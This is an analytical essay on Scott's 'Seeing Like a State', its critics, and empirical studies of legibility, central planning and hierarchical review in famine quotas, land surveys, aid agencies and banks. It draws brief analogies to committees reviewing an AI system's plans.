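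### Four mechanisms and the evidence for each

Scott's phrase "seeing like a state" covers at least four ways these schemes could go wrong, and each case provides much better evidence for some of them than for others.

| Mechanism | Tanzania | Soviet collectivization | Brasília |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge lost | Strong: farmers moved to soils they didn't know | Moderate: strips disappeared, but confiscation did more harm | Weak: few people lived on the site |
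| Feedback suppressed | Moderate: the party closed down independent villages | Strong: officials faced punishment for reporting poor harvests | Weak: residents protested and won concessions |
| Plan copied without adaptation | Moderate: similar layouts in very different districts | Strong for the giant state grain farms | Strong: Le Corbusier's model |
| Order judged by how it looked | Moderate: neat rows of houses along roads | Weak: control of grain mattered more | Strong: a city drawn to impress from the air |

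Tanzania provides the best evidence that people lost local knowledge when they moved to planned villages. Families who moved even a few miles might no longer know when to plant or which crops would survive, and nobody in the new village could tell them.

The Soviet case is the best evidence for suppressed feedback. Soon after the Bolsheviks took power, the German revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg warned that they would have no way to correct their mistakes without free elections, a free press and open argument. She was proved right in 1937, when the census found millions fewer people than the leadership expected, and the leadership suppressed the results and arrested the statisticians.

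Copying also happened on Soviet farms. Scott describes how three American specialists spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room in December 1928 planning a gigantic wheat farm for a Soviet site they had never seen. They modelled it on large mechanised farms in the American West. The farm, near Rostov-on-Don, produced a lot of wheat in its early years but lost a lot of money.

The clearest example of order judged by its looks comes from Ethiopia, where the government of Mengistu Haile Mariam forced people into villages in the 1980s. Scott quotes a report of a farmer who had to move his large, well-built house about twenty feet so that it would line up with the others in its row. The move seems to have achieved nothing except a straighter line. Straight layouts can be useful to rulers, though. The architect Palladio recommended straight, even roads partly because armies could march along them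 easily, and a grid presumably also makes a village easier for soldiers to search.

Two of the four mechanisms have little to do with legibility. A government that punishes people for reporting bad news will also ruin a complicated plan that nobody understands, and planners can copy a complicated plan as thoughtlessly as a simple one. Lost local knowledge is more closely related to legibility, since officials moved people partly to count and reach them. Judging order by its appearance seems the easiest mistake to make without force. A committee reviewing an AI system's plans could make it by preferring the one with the neater diagram.

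### Seabright's two arguments

The economist Paul Seabright, who reviewed *Seeing Like a State* for the London Review of Books in 1999, thinks Scott runs two arguments together. The first, which he finds compelling, is that some schemes failed because planners assumed that whatever looked neat and comprehensible must also work. The second is that all systematic plans based on simplification and generalisation are bound to fail. Seabright thinks this is obvious if it means only that plans disappoint their keenest supporters, and plainly untrue if it means that the world would have been better off without any of them.

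Seabright grants that Scott never quite states the strong version, but complains that Scott suggests it by listing modern scientific agriculture with Soviet collectivization and describing the listed episodes as tragedies. Scientific agriculture has caused serious environmental problems, but it has also fed a great many people. Seabright makes the same point about medicine. Scott praises pre-scientific discoveries such as variolation, an early way of inoculating people against smallpox, but traditional healers also bled their patients, and in some poor countries people cut umbilical cords with dirty sickles. Infant mortality fell mainly because modern hygiene and public health replaced such practices.

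Seabright also argues that readers are so easily persuaded because people like stories in which book learning fails. He tells one in which it succeeds. In the early 1970s Aimé and Véronique Guibert, who had never made wine, bought land in the Languedoc, and two professors told them that its climate was ideal for great wine. They followed the professors' advice, and by the late 1990s their 1986 vintage was selling for £65 a bottle. Seabright says that when he starts telling this story, nobody expects it to end well.

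However, the vineyard proves less than Seabright wants. Citing one success is as selective as citing one failure. The professors, one of whom was a geologist who specialised in wine, also had expert knowledge of the place, and they replaced tradition with science without ignoring local conditions. The Guiberts, a rich couple, could have stopped at any time, and only they would have borne the losses if the professors had been wrong.

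Scott can use his four conditions to answer the strong reading. When an agronomist recommends a new wheat to farmers who are free to refuse it, the two political conditions (an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist) are missing, so Scott's theory doesn't imply that the wheat will fail. But this answer weakens the book's treatment of agriculture, because Scott then has little reason to discuss farm science in free countries alongside Stalin. It also doesn't answer Seabright's complaint about comparisons. Scott rarely says what would have happened without a scheme, so even a reader who accepts every harm he describes can't tell whether the scheme did more harm than good.

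### How much of the harm came from force

Scott's critics can accept his facts and still argue that the damage came mostly from governments that could burn people's houses and take their food, and that legibility contributed little. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), an essay on the Understanding Society blog, gives the two causes more equal weight, attributing the disasters Scott describes to arrogance about knowledge combined with authoritarian power.

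Tanzania provides something close to a test, because Nyerere wanted people to live in villages both before and after 1973, when the government turned from persuasion to force. The policy did fairly little damage before the change and more after it. This supports the critics, but far fewer people moved in the earlier period, so the limited damage doesn't show that the plan was harmless. Force also doesn't explain why so many villages ended up on dry land, since soldiers could have driven families to good land just as easily.

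Soviet history supports the critics more strongly. During the civil war of 1918–21, the government seized grain from peasants who still farmed their own strips, and the famine of 1921–22 killed about five million people. War and drought also contributed heavily to the famine. The seizures still show that a state can confiscate food on a terrible scale without first making the countryside legible, though collective farms later made confiscation more thorough.

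The three cases also fit the view that harm rises with coercion. The Soviet government used the most violence and caused by far the most deaths. Tanzania's government used less violence, and Brazil's elected government in the 1950s mainly excluded people from housing. Three cases can't establish a trend, and the Soviet Union differed from Brazil in many other ways. Statistical studies of China's famine can provide stronger evidence because they compare many places under one government.

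This objection partly restates Scott's own position, since an authoritarian state is the third of his conditions. If all four conditions are necessary for a disaster, removing any one of them prevents it, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage each caused. The objection still counts against the way people usually cite the book, as though a demand for legibility were dangerous by itself. None of these cases shows a government causing mass death through legibility alone.

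Legibility can, however, be in place long before a government misuses it. *Book Review* gives the example of the Netherlands, where accurate population records helped the German occupiers find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews died. Dutch officials had compiled the records for ordinary administration. The killing required the occupation, as the critics rightly say, but a less complete register would probably have saved lives.

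### The missing successes

Scott openly chose failed schemes for *Seeing Like a State*, which is subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. Biggs (2002), in *James C. Scott. Seeing Like a State*, calls the book a classic of "structural dysfunctionalism", a play on structural functionalism, the school of sociology that explains institutions by the useful functions they serve. The cases become misleading when readers treat them as a representative sample of state schemes.

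Suppose governments launched 1,000 schemes that made some part of society easier for officials to understand, and 20 failed badly. An accurate account of eight of those failures would not tell readers that 98 percent of the schemes avoided disaster. Readers would also need to know how often comparable schemes failed badly when officials left local arrangements alone. If that rate were 4 percent, the schemes that increased legibility would have been half as likely to fail badly. Scott's cases are examples of failures and don't establish either rate.

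DeLong wonders why Scott opened with German forestry rather than the English agricultural revolution, in which farmers and landowners experimented systematically with crop rotations and soil nutrients and learned to farm productively without exhausting the land. That story would have been just as much about systematic knowledge, but with a good outcome.

Standard measures are another success, and a strong example of legibility serving ordinary people as well as the state. In a passage that *Book Review* reprints, Scott cites the historian Witold Kula's estimate that the bushel French lords used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Peasants complained about such tricks in the lists of grievances drawn up before the Revolution, and the revolutionaries presented the metre as the one just measure that ordinary people had long wanted. But many people disliked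 the metric units, and the government allowed modified versions of the old ones from 1812 before making the metric system compulsory in 1840. In his reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, Donald Boudreaux adds that standardisation helped strangers do business over long distances and may have sped up the Industrial Revolution.

Public health depends on legibility even more directly, because doctors can't contain an epidemic without counting cases. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, intensified in 1967, began with a simple plan to vaccinate nearly everyone. A team in eastern Nigeria that was short of vaccine instead traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, which worked so well that the campaign adopted the method widely. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign was ambitious, scientific and run from a distance, and vaccinators in parts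 of South Asia sometimes used force. It differed from villagization most clearly in that its leaders readily changed the plan when a field team found a better method.

Scott's defence is that he never offered a failure rate, only the claim that the four conditions together produce the worst disasters. The metre is therefore not a counterexample, and smallpox mostly isn't one either. But he found his conditions by looking at disasters, so he can't use the same disasters to show that the conditions reliably lead to one. Showing that would require searching for schemes that met all four conditions and turned out well, which Scott didn't do. The selection objection therefore still applies fully to any general rule. It is much weaker against the claim that the mechanisms exist, because a single well-documented village on dry land is enough to show that planners can lose knowledge they needed.

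### Local power in illegible places

Even a complete count of failed schemes would leave out the harm that people suffer because officials can't see them. DeLong illustrates this in Cato Unbound with an example from the late Roman Empire. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away soldiers whom the state had trained and paid to defend the frontiers. The landlords used them as private enforcers on their estates. A tenant called Anoup, whose cattle had died and who had borrowed 15 gold coins, wrote to his landlord Flavius Apion begging for mercy. Anoup was legally free but called himself a slave and addressed Apion as his lord. It is hard to believe that the emperor's inability to see what was happening on the estate made Anoup any freer.

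The political theorist Jacob T. Levy defends Scott in the same discussion. He points out that many people besides rich taxpayers have tried to avoid state oversight, including hill peoples who moved beyond the reach of conscription and taxes. He takes their choice as evidence that the freedom was worth having. He also recalls Adam Smith's warning about rulers who treat every local privilege as an obstacle to their plans. Levy acknowledges that Smith's sympathy for established orders sounds more like what DeLong worries about than like Scott's own aims.

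Scott's four conditions are little help against DeLong's objection, because they describe how states cause disasters, and Anoup's trouble was an everyday one that no state had planned. Scott knows that local elites exploit illegibility, as his example of the lords' baskets shows. But he doesn't weigh that harm against the harm done by planners, so DeLong's objection still holds as a criticism of what Scott leaves out.

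Governments can also abuse the objection. Soviet officials justified collectivization partly by claiming to rescue poor peasants from kulaks, but many of the people they deported had owned little more than their neighbours. Greater legibility also doesn't protect people if their local oppressor works for the state. Flavius Apion had served as Justinian's praetorian prefect, so an accurate report on how he treated his tenants might well have gone to his own office.

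## Statistical studies of states: measured costs and benefits of legibility

The history of a failed scheme can't show how the same places would have fared without it. Economists and political scientists get closer to an answer by comparing many places where a rule applied with different force, or where it applied on only one side of a line. Hardly any set out to test Scott's argument, but they have studied grain quotas, farmland grids, housing plots and census accuracy, all of which bear on how easily officials can read a society. Their estimates range from millions of deaths to gains in land value that have lasted into this century.

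### China's grain quotas, 1959–61

Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in China from 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside. By then the state controlled the whole grain supply. It banned private stores and trade, kept peasants from leaving their villages, and collected a quota from every area after the autumn harvest to feed the cities, pay for imported equipment and fill its reserves. Most researchers agree that the 1959 harvest was poor and that the government took too much of it.

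Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the countryside still had enough to eat on average. In the 19 provinces they studied, home to 77 percent of the population, rural people had about 2,329 calories of grain each per day after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest. Staying alive took about 804, averaged over adults and children, by a deliberately high estimate. Millions could starve in those conditions only if the food was very unevenly distributed.

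One would expect people to starve where the land was poor. Meng and colleagues found the reverse. They estimated

log *D* = α log *G* + β (log *G* × *F*) + controls,

where *D* is the number of deaths in a province in the year after a harvest, *G* is the size of that harvest, and *F* is 1 for the harvests of 1958 to 1960 and 0 for all others. The controls include population, so the equation in effect compares grain per head with deaths per head. In ordinary years output made no clear difference, and α was close to zero. In the famine years α + β was about 0.14, which means that a province growing twice as much grain per head had about 10 percent more deaths (2 to the power of 0.14 is about 1.10).

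Officials exaggerated harvests during Mao's Great Leap Forward, so the researchers avoided relying on reported output. Instead, they estimated each province's grain production in the famine years from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using a formula based on other years. To check the death figures, they used the 1990 census, which shows how many people born in each year were still alive. Across 511 rural counties, those with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born during the famine. The pattern also held between counties in the same province.

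Meng and colleagues attribute it to how the government set quotas. Planners fixed each area's quota before the harvest, based on verified past harvests and an allowance for food and seed. Verification often took more than a year, so the figures behind a quota were usually at least two years old. Productive areas gave up a larger share of their grain, and the quota stayed the same when the harvest failed.

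Their worked example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food a year. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both lose a fifth of their crop and grow 200 and 136. The average harvest is about 403 tons, so the government aims to give each of the three 134 tons by taking 106 from A and 29 from B every year for the city. In a normal year A keeps 144 tons and B keeps 141. In a bad year B keeps 107, but A, which has the better land, keeps only 94 and goes hungry, even though the total harvest of 336 tons is enough to give each of the three 112.

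To estimate how many deaths the rule caused, the researchers calculated the gap between the harvest planners would have expected in each province and the harvest it probably had. Deaths rose with the gap. The researchers then compared the deaths predicted from these gaps with the deaths predicted if every gap had been zero, and attributed 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths to the inflexible quotas. This effect depended heavily on how much the gap varied between provinces. The average gap was only about 15 kilograms of grain per person, and they estimate that deaths would hardly have risen if every province had faced that same gap.

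The percentages are rough, and Meng and colleagues call the magnitudes illustrative. They had to reconstruct the government's expectations from past growth, and they can't separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late. A flexible system would also have saved people only if leaders in Beijing had believed the bad news, and when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns in July 1959, the other leaders did not act on them. The researchers control for political zeal in each province and find that the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. But the top leaders' refusal to listen affected every province at once, so comparing provinces can't remove its effect. Some of the 32 to 43 percent is probably due to suppressed feedback rather than to the quota rule itself.

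It isn't clear that these deaths should count as a cost of legibility. The quota was a simple, legible rule, but the government relied on it partly because the countryside was illegible. Roads and communications were poor, a purge in 1957 had removed many capable officials, and a committee of about seven people made nearly all the decisions about procurement. The centre also couldn't trust local leaders, who sometimes hid grain and sometimes overstated their harvests to please their superiors. A fixed quota gave them less reason to misreport.

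A rule can be simple without being rigid. In the worked example, suppose the government instead takes 42 percent of A's harvest and 17 percent of B's. In a normal year it collects almost the same amount as before. In a bad year A keeps 116 tons, B keeps 113 and the city gets 107, so nobody goes hungry. A committee could understand this rule as easily as the fixed tonnage. But the government would have to know the size of each year's harvest, and farmers could keep more grain by hiding some of it.

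After the famine the government kept its method of setting quotas but cut its share of the harvest from a peak of almost 30 percent during the famine to around 10 percent in 1965. China had no more famines. But output per head also never again fell as much as the 15 percent it fell in 1959, so the quotas weren't tested as severely again. Still, people seem to have been able to survive a rigid rule once it left them a reserve.

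### Two ways of dividing Ohio

A simple rule imposed from a distance worked much better in the United States. In the older eastern states, people marked out land by metes and bounds, describing each plot by its perimeter. A deed might run from a white oak to a large stone and then along a creek, which neighbours could follow as long as the oak stood. From 1785 the federal government divided its western land into one-mile squares on a common grid, so a buyer who had never been to Ohio could identify a farm there from a few numbers.

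Ohio ended up with both systems. Virginia had kept a large tract there to reward its Revolutionary War soldiers, and the claimants marked out their plots in the old way, while the grid covered the land around them. In *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions*, Libecap and Lueck (2011) treat this as a natural experiment, meaning that which system neighbouring land received did not depend on the quality of the land. They find that the grid brought large net gains in land value in the nineteenth century, and that the gains persist in the twenty-first. An earlier version, *The Demarcation of Property*, gives reasons to expect such gains: uniform plots should make land easier to sell, cause fewer disputes, and encourage owners to invest and governments to build roads.

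Surveyors drew the grid without regard to topography, so a square farm could have a ridge through the middle and no access to water. Scott accuses planners of ignoring just this sort of local detail. But the survey only set property boundaries. The owner could still plough along the slope, leave the ridge as woodland, or sell a corner to the neighbour with the spring.

Land values may slightly overstate the gains in farming, because a plot that is easier to sell will fetch more even if it grows no more corn. The two areas also differed in more than their boundaries. Speculators bought many of the soldiers' claims and may have managed or sold the land differently. Comparing land prices also can't measure the harm to the Native peoples of Ohio, who lost their land under both systems.

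### House plots and villages in Tanzania

In the same decade that Nyerere's government forced farmers into villages, it took a gentler approach in cities. Its Sites and Services projects provided basic infrastructure on empty land and left people to build their own houses. Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2021), in *Planning ahead for better neighborhoods*, studied these projects in seven cities using a spatial regression discontinuity design, which compares places just inside a boundary with places just outside it, assuming little else changes there. The land on both sides had been empty before people settled it.

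By the 2010s the planned areas had larger houses, more of them with several storeys, and better connections to electricity, water and basic sanitation. They also attracted better-educated residents, but Michaels and colleagues found that the difference in education was too small to explain the difference in housing.

Satellite images show that the planned areas were also more orderly, but that alone shouldn't count for much, because the planners Scott describes also admired straight rows from above. A water connection is better evidence that residents gained something. But the study measures neighbourhoods rather than the people who might have lived in them, and a poor family that couldn't get a plot may have settled somewhere worse.

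The projects supplied both a layout and infrastructure, so it is hard to know which helped. About half the projects brought infrastructure to existing squatter settlements, where people had already built their houses. Michaels and colleagues report that these places now look, if anything, worse than the unplanned areas used for comparison. This suggests that pipes and roads alone weren't enough and the layout had to come first. But the squatter settlements had no natural comparison group, and they may have started out on worse land or with poorer residents.

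The compulsory villages are harder to study in this way. The campaign reached so much of the countryside that the districts it passed over were unusual, often because people there already lived close together. A researcher would also have to weigh gains against losses. A girl whose family moved in 1974 might have learned to read at the new village school while her parents walked for an hour to worse fields. Thirty years later, the move could look like a success in a literacy survey and a failure in a harvest survey.

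### Ages that end in zero

The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured the legibility of whole countries by the errors in the ages recorded in censuses. They had already used census accuracy to study the reach of the state in a working paper, *The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang 2013). A person who has never needed a birth certificate may not know her exact age and will say "about forty". An official who doesn't want to climb to a remote farm may ask a neighbour and write down a round number. The census then records too many people aged 30, 35 and 40, a pattern demographers call age heaping.

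The simplest measure of it is the Whipple index,

*W* = 100 × *N*₀,₅ / (0.2 × *N*),

where *N* is the number of people counted and *N*₀,₅ is the number whose reported age ends in 0 or 5. About a fifth of ages should end in one of those digits. If 400 people in a thousand report such an age, where one would expect 200, the index is 200. Lee and Zhang mainly used the Myers index, which covers all ten final digits and runs from 0 to 90. It can be read as the smallest percentage of people who must have reported a wrong final digit.

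Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of unsigned study notes, reports the results of Lee and Zhang's 2017 article, which covers 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. Myers scores ranged from about 0.2 in Canada in 1991 to almost 46 in Pakistan in 1973. Across provinces in 12 countries, an increase of one standard deviation in legibility was associated with 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations more income tax revenue, depending on the model. Across up to 111 countries, the more legible ones had lower infant mortality, higher literacy and more children in primary school. For Kenya in the 2000s, the estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in legibility would be associated with about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

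That would be a very large benefit if better records caused it, but Lee and Zhang reportedly call their results suggestive rather than causal. Literacy is the most doubtful outcome. People who have been to school are more likely to know their age, and economic historians use the same heaping to measure numeracy, so schooling could be causing the accurate ages. The measure also tracks standard ratings of government quality fairly closely. Lee and Zhang use this to show that the measure is valid, but it also means that "legible" countries may simply be well-governed ones.

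### Legibility or a strong state?

Adding control variables wouldn't be enough to solve this problem, because legibility and state development can each produce the other. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) traces the process in colonial Mexico. Where the Spanish Crown couldn't observe the local economy, it left government to powerful local elites, who kept some of the revenue. Once it could observe more, it had reason to replace them with its own agents, and then to pay for censuses and tax offices to monitor those agents.

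If better information strengthens a state, and a stronger state then gathers better information, a correlation between the two across countries reflects both effects. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* tests for the first effect using the introduction of a new method of refining silver. The method needed mercury, which the Crown monopolised, so mercury sales gave officials a good idea of how much silver each district was producing. The study finds that this sudden improvement in the Crown's information led to more direct rule.

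Other measures of legibility have the same problem. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2019), in *The Lay of the Land*, built an index of "information capacity" for 85 states, going back to 1789, from institutions such as regular censuses, population registers and statistical agencies. The index goes back much further than the age-heaping measure, but a weak state may also be unable to afford a statistical agency. vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, add detailed histories of Argentina and Chile to a cross-national analysis, and conclude that information capacity contributes to the capacity to tax. The histories help to establish which of the two capacities came first, though only in those two countries.

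Some evidence also suggests that information alone may achieve little. *The Limits of Information Capacity (2026)* examines the land register that Napoleon's government began in France, and argues that when politics is unstable the effects on revenue may stay local. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compares government records of the same schools and clinics in different databases. His preliminary answer to what happens when a school or clinic becomes legible is "not much". These results are a reason not to expect a better census alone to save 17 infants in every thousand.

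Ohio is the best of these cases for isolating the effect of legibility, since people on both sides of the line lived under the same state government. In the Tanzanian cities, one government also ruled both sides, but it spent more on one of them. The effect is hardest to isolate in China, because a weak capacity to gather information was one reason for the rigid rule.

### Frameworks and directives

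Outcomes in these studies seem to have been better where the state's scheme left people room to adapt. The Ohio grid and the Tanzanian plots were frameworks that fixed how to describe and locate something but let people decide what to do with it, and both were associated with gains. The grain quota was a directive that fixed what people had to do whatever happened to their crop, and it was associated with a catastrophe. If this pattern holds generally, simplicity is much less dangerous when people can adapt within it.

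China offers a partial test, because the government loosened its control before the famine ended. From the summer of 1960 it let households store and cook their own food and plant strips of sweet potatoes, and it sometimes ignored the black market in grain. The link between high output and high mortality disappeared for the 1960 harvest, as expected if freedom to adapt saved lives. But the government also took a smaller share of that harvest, and in 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. Either change alone could have removed the link.

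China and Ohio are also hard to compare fairly. The China study counts deaths over three years, while the Ohio study measures land prices over two centuries, and nobody in Ohio was banned from moving away or buying food. A fair test would compare similar places under the same simple rule, with only some allowed to depart from it.

Some directives are plainly good. A law that everyone must drive on the right leaves no room for local knowledge, but it works because every driver needs the same thing from it. Frameworks can also do great harm. From 1887 the United States divided many Native American reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. The plots were as legible as those in Ohio, but outsiders had decided who would get the land.

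The percentage rule in the grain example is harder to fit to the pattern, because it is still a directive. Farmers have no say in how much they hand over, yet nobody starves, because the amount falls with the harvest. So it is probably more useful to distinguish arrangements by whether anything in them can adjust when conditions change. A framework usually leaves the adjustment to the people living in it, while a directive can adjust only if the rule says how.

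The plan for supplying hospitals with medicines could set a fixed weekly delivery, which resembles the fixed quota and would leave a hospital short in an epidemic. A rule that tops up every hospital to thirty days' stock is just as easy for a committee to follow, and it sends more medicine where patients are using more. Like the percentage rule, it depends on an honest count, and a pharmacist who fears a shortage has a reason to underreport stock.

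## Organisations whose plans must satisfy a distant reviewer

A pharmacist who reports her stock to a ministry knows things about it that the ministry doesn't, and an AI system would be in a similar position with the committee that reviews its plan. Organisations have long faced this difficulty when an aid worker justifies a project to a head office on another continent, or a loan officer justifies a loan to a manager who has never met the borrower. In these cases, as in plan review, someone who knows the details has to satisfy someone who knows fewer of them. Scott's villagers never submitted a plan to anyone, so studies of these organisations are a closer comparison than the histories of forests and villages.

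Researchers who study banks distinguish between hard and soft information, as José Liberti and Mitchell Petersen describe in their review *Information: Hard and Soft* (2019). Hard information consists of facts that people can record, usually as numbers, and pass on without loss, such as a borrower's income. Soft information depends on the person who formed it, such as a loan officer's impression that a shopkeeper is honest. Liberti and Petersen treat these as two ends of a scale. An officer can turn the impression into "honesty: 4 out of 5", which the head office can store and average, but nobody there will know what she meant by a 4. A plan that has to satisfy a distant reviewer will therefore tend to rest on hard information. How much this harms the plan depends on how useful the soft information was.

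### Aid agencies in unpredictable countries

The political scientist Dan Honig argues in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) that aid agencies often do better when they let field staff use their own judgement. Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, gives the main statistical test in full. He collected the success ratings of 9,312 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013, and put them on a scale from 1 to 6. He expected tight control to do the most harm where conditions change quickly, so he estimated

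*S* = β₁*F* + β₂(*F* × *A*) + controls,

where *S* is a project's rating, *F* is the fragility of the country's government on an index that runs up to 25, and *A* is the agency's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. The controls remove each agency's average rating, so an agency gains nothing by marking its own work generously.

In the simplest version, β₁ was −0.170 and β₂ was 0.205, so each extra point of fragility lowered ratings by about 0.055 at the least autonomous agency in the data (*A* = 0.56) and by about 0.006 at the most autonomous (*A* = 0.80). Nigeria was ten points more fragile than Armenia in 2014. The equation predicts that the least autonomous agency's ratings would be more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, and the most autonomous agency's only 0.06 lower. Half a point is fairly large, at nearly half a standard deviation.

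The equation can't show which agency did better overall, because its statistical controls also remove any real difference in average quality. A tightly managed agency might have done better in Armenia. Honig expects tight control to work well where the task resembles baking a cake from a precise recipe.

The pattern held when Honig compared projects within the same country over time and within the same sector, though it was weaker within sectors. It also held when he accounted for who wrote the evaluation. The measure of autonomy is a bigger worry. It combines survey answers about, for example, whether an agency used the recipient government's own accounting and purchasing systems, and whether the recipient had to spend the money with the donor country's firms. These answers don't directly measure how much field staff have to report. A separate survey of aid experts gave similar scores (a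 correlation of 0.73), which lends the measure some support. But Honig's comparison covered only nine agencies, and none of them was among the ten least autonomous of the 33 he scored.

One of those ten was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ranked 30th. Honig used interviews to compare it with the UK's Department for International Development (DFID), which ranked second. In the mid-2000s both agencies wanted to help South African municipalities with their accounts, billing and debts. USAID's contractors sent trainers to give sessions on agreed topics, then reported how many sessions they held and how many people came. One person involved described this as counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they would report against.

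Honig judges DFID's project substantially more successful than USAID's, though not an overwhelming success. People who worked on USAID's project told him that the training achieved little and that the targets made it hard to change course. By some accounts, USAID eventually placed its own advisers in municipalities because South African officials had seen DFID's project do better.

The two projects differed in more than their reporting. A resident adviser will probably teach a municipal accountant more than a one-day course would, even if both teachers fill in the same forms. Honig answers that USAID chose courses because it needed countable results, which is plausible but hard to establish from one pair of projects.

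### Roads and buildings in Nigeria and Ghana

The aid agencies mostly rated their own projects. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, had a better measure of success, because independent engineers had assessed whether 4,700 Nigerian civil service projects were finished. Most were construction projects such as roads and buildings, according to Rasul and Rogger's summary. They surveyed management practices in the organisations responsible, asking how much freedom officials had in their work and how much their superiors monitored and rewarded them.

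In the 2013 working paper, organisations that gave officials one standard deviation more autonomy had project completion rates about 18 percent higher, while those with one standard deviation more monitoring and incentives had rates about 14 percent lower. More than a third of the projects never started. In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams found the same two patterns in 3,600 projects of Ghana's civil service.

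Lost soft information may not explain these results. A finished road is about as easy to check from a distance as anything a government produces, so officials should have been able to report on it without losing much information. Rasul and Rogger partly blame badly aimed incentives. Officials had many tasks, and rewarding a few tasks drew effort away from the rest.

The direction of causation is also unclear. A minister may start monitoring an organisation closely because its projects keep failing, or give a free hand to one whose officials are unusually good. Either practice would produce the Nigerian pattern even if monitoring helped.

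### One more manager in the branch

Skrastins and Vig's *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (2019) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It studies a state-owned Indian bank with more than 2,000 branches from 1999 to early 2006. When a branch's loans and deposits stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, the bank upgraded it by adding staff and appointing a more senior manager. The bank could also downgrade a branch that had shrunk. It reorganised about 500 branches under this rule, which its head office had set before the study began.

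A junior manager could approve a loan of up to 500,000 rupees (about $11,000) both before and after an upgrade, but afterwards a superior could overrule him. Skrastins and Vig compared these small loans, made to first-time individual borrowers, with similar loans at branches that hadn't changed. They estimated

*y* = branch effect + quarter effect + δ*L*,

where *L* is the branch's level from 1 to 3 and δ is the effect of one more layer of management on an outcome *y*.

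With an extra layer, new lending fell by 9.9 percent. The share of lending that was at least 60 days late within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2 percent, and the yearly return on the loans fell by one percentage point, from an average of 7 percent. Greater caution alone would have reduced bad loans as well as lending, so the rise in bad loans suggests that the branches had become worse at telling borrowers apart. They also gave borrowers more similar amounts, with the standard deviation of loan sizes falling by 9.5 percent.

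For larger loans, the upgrade moved decisions closer to the borrower. Previously the branch posted these applications to a regional office or higher, and an answer took about two months, compared with ten days for a loan decided in the branch. After the upgrade the branch could decide many of them itself, and it made more of these loans and varied their size more. A general decline in the branch's work would not explain why small and large loans moved in opposite directions.

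The new manager worked in the same building as the junior one, so physical distance can't have caused the losses on small loans. Adding one more person with the power to say no seems to have been enough to cause them. If so, removing a layer should have reversed the damage, but on average downgraded branches showed no clear improvement. Skrastins and Vig attribute this to surplus staff, who were hard to move. Lending did improve after a downgrade where a growing branch nearby could take them, though the evidence on late payments and returns is statistically weak.

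The reorganisation may still have been good for the bank. Upgrades freed regional offices from routine applications, the bank's profits rose, and it opened branches in 43 districts where no bank had operated before. Skrastins and Vig don't credit the reorganisation with any of this because they had no second bank to compare it with.

### What staff stop finding out

A reviewer can cause the loss of soft information in two ways. The loan officer may know that the shopkeeper is honest but fail to convince her superior, or she may never find out because her opinion won't count. Honig takes the second possibility from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who argued that people don't gather information they can't use. One USAID employee told him that very few of her colleagues learned much about the country beyond the embassy walls, because they had no way to act on what they learned.

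The difference matters to anyone designing a review. If staff know something but can't get it across, the reviewer can ask better questions or visit the site. If nobody gathered the information, staff will answer honestly and the file will look complete. A reviewer could approve a hospital supply plan without learning that a bridge on the delivery route floods each spring, because whoever drew up the plan had no reason to ask.

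Skrastins and Vig can't tell whether people in their bank gathered less information or shared less of it. Massa and Zhang (2017), in *Effects of Team Hierarchies on Bond Investing*, interpret their results as evidence of both. They found that bond funds with several layers of management bought fewer bonds from local firms, followed the market more closely and earned less. A manager's own enquiries should be most useful for local firms, so these funds seem to have shifted towards investments that are easier to defend with published figures.

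The South African training sessions are a clearer case of people choosing work because it is easy to document. *Managing Better* (Honig, 2020) describes how the controls that legislatures and boards demand tend to push projects towards results that staff can measure and report. Even after cutting the number from 500, USAID had about 200 standard indicators for its projects by 2016. Its reports from South Africa seem to have been accurate, since the sessions took place and people attended them. USAID had a simplified plan and a truthful account of it, so a stricter check on the numbers would not have revealed the problem.

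People might also trim a plan so that it escapes review. Skrastins and Vig imagine a manager who can approve 500,000 rupees and meets a good borrower who wants 550,000. He knows the regional office would refuse, so he offers 500,000. If this were common, many loans would be just below the limit. Skrastins and Vig looked for such a cluster and didn't find one.

### Where control paid off

The Indian bank also provides some of the best evidence for review. A survey by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, asked people in each Indian state whether they had paid a bribe for banking services, usually to get a loan. The share who said yes ranged from 1.2 percent in West Bengal to 39.2 percent in Bihar. An extra manager did less harm in the more corrupt states, and Skrastins and Vig estimate that the harm would vanish where between a quarter and a third of people had paid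 bribes. They argue that branches in more corrupt states still lost information when a manager was added, but that the manager also made it harder for junior staff to take bribes for loans. They inferred this from the pattern of lending and didn't observe any bribes directly.

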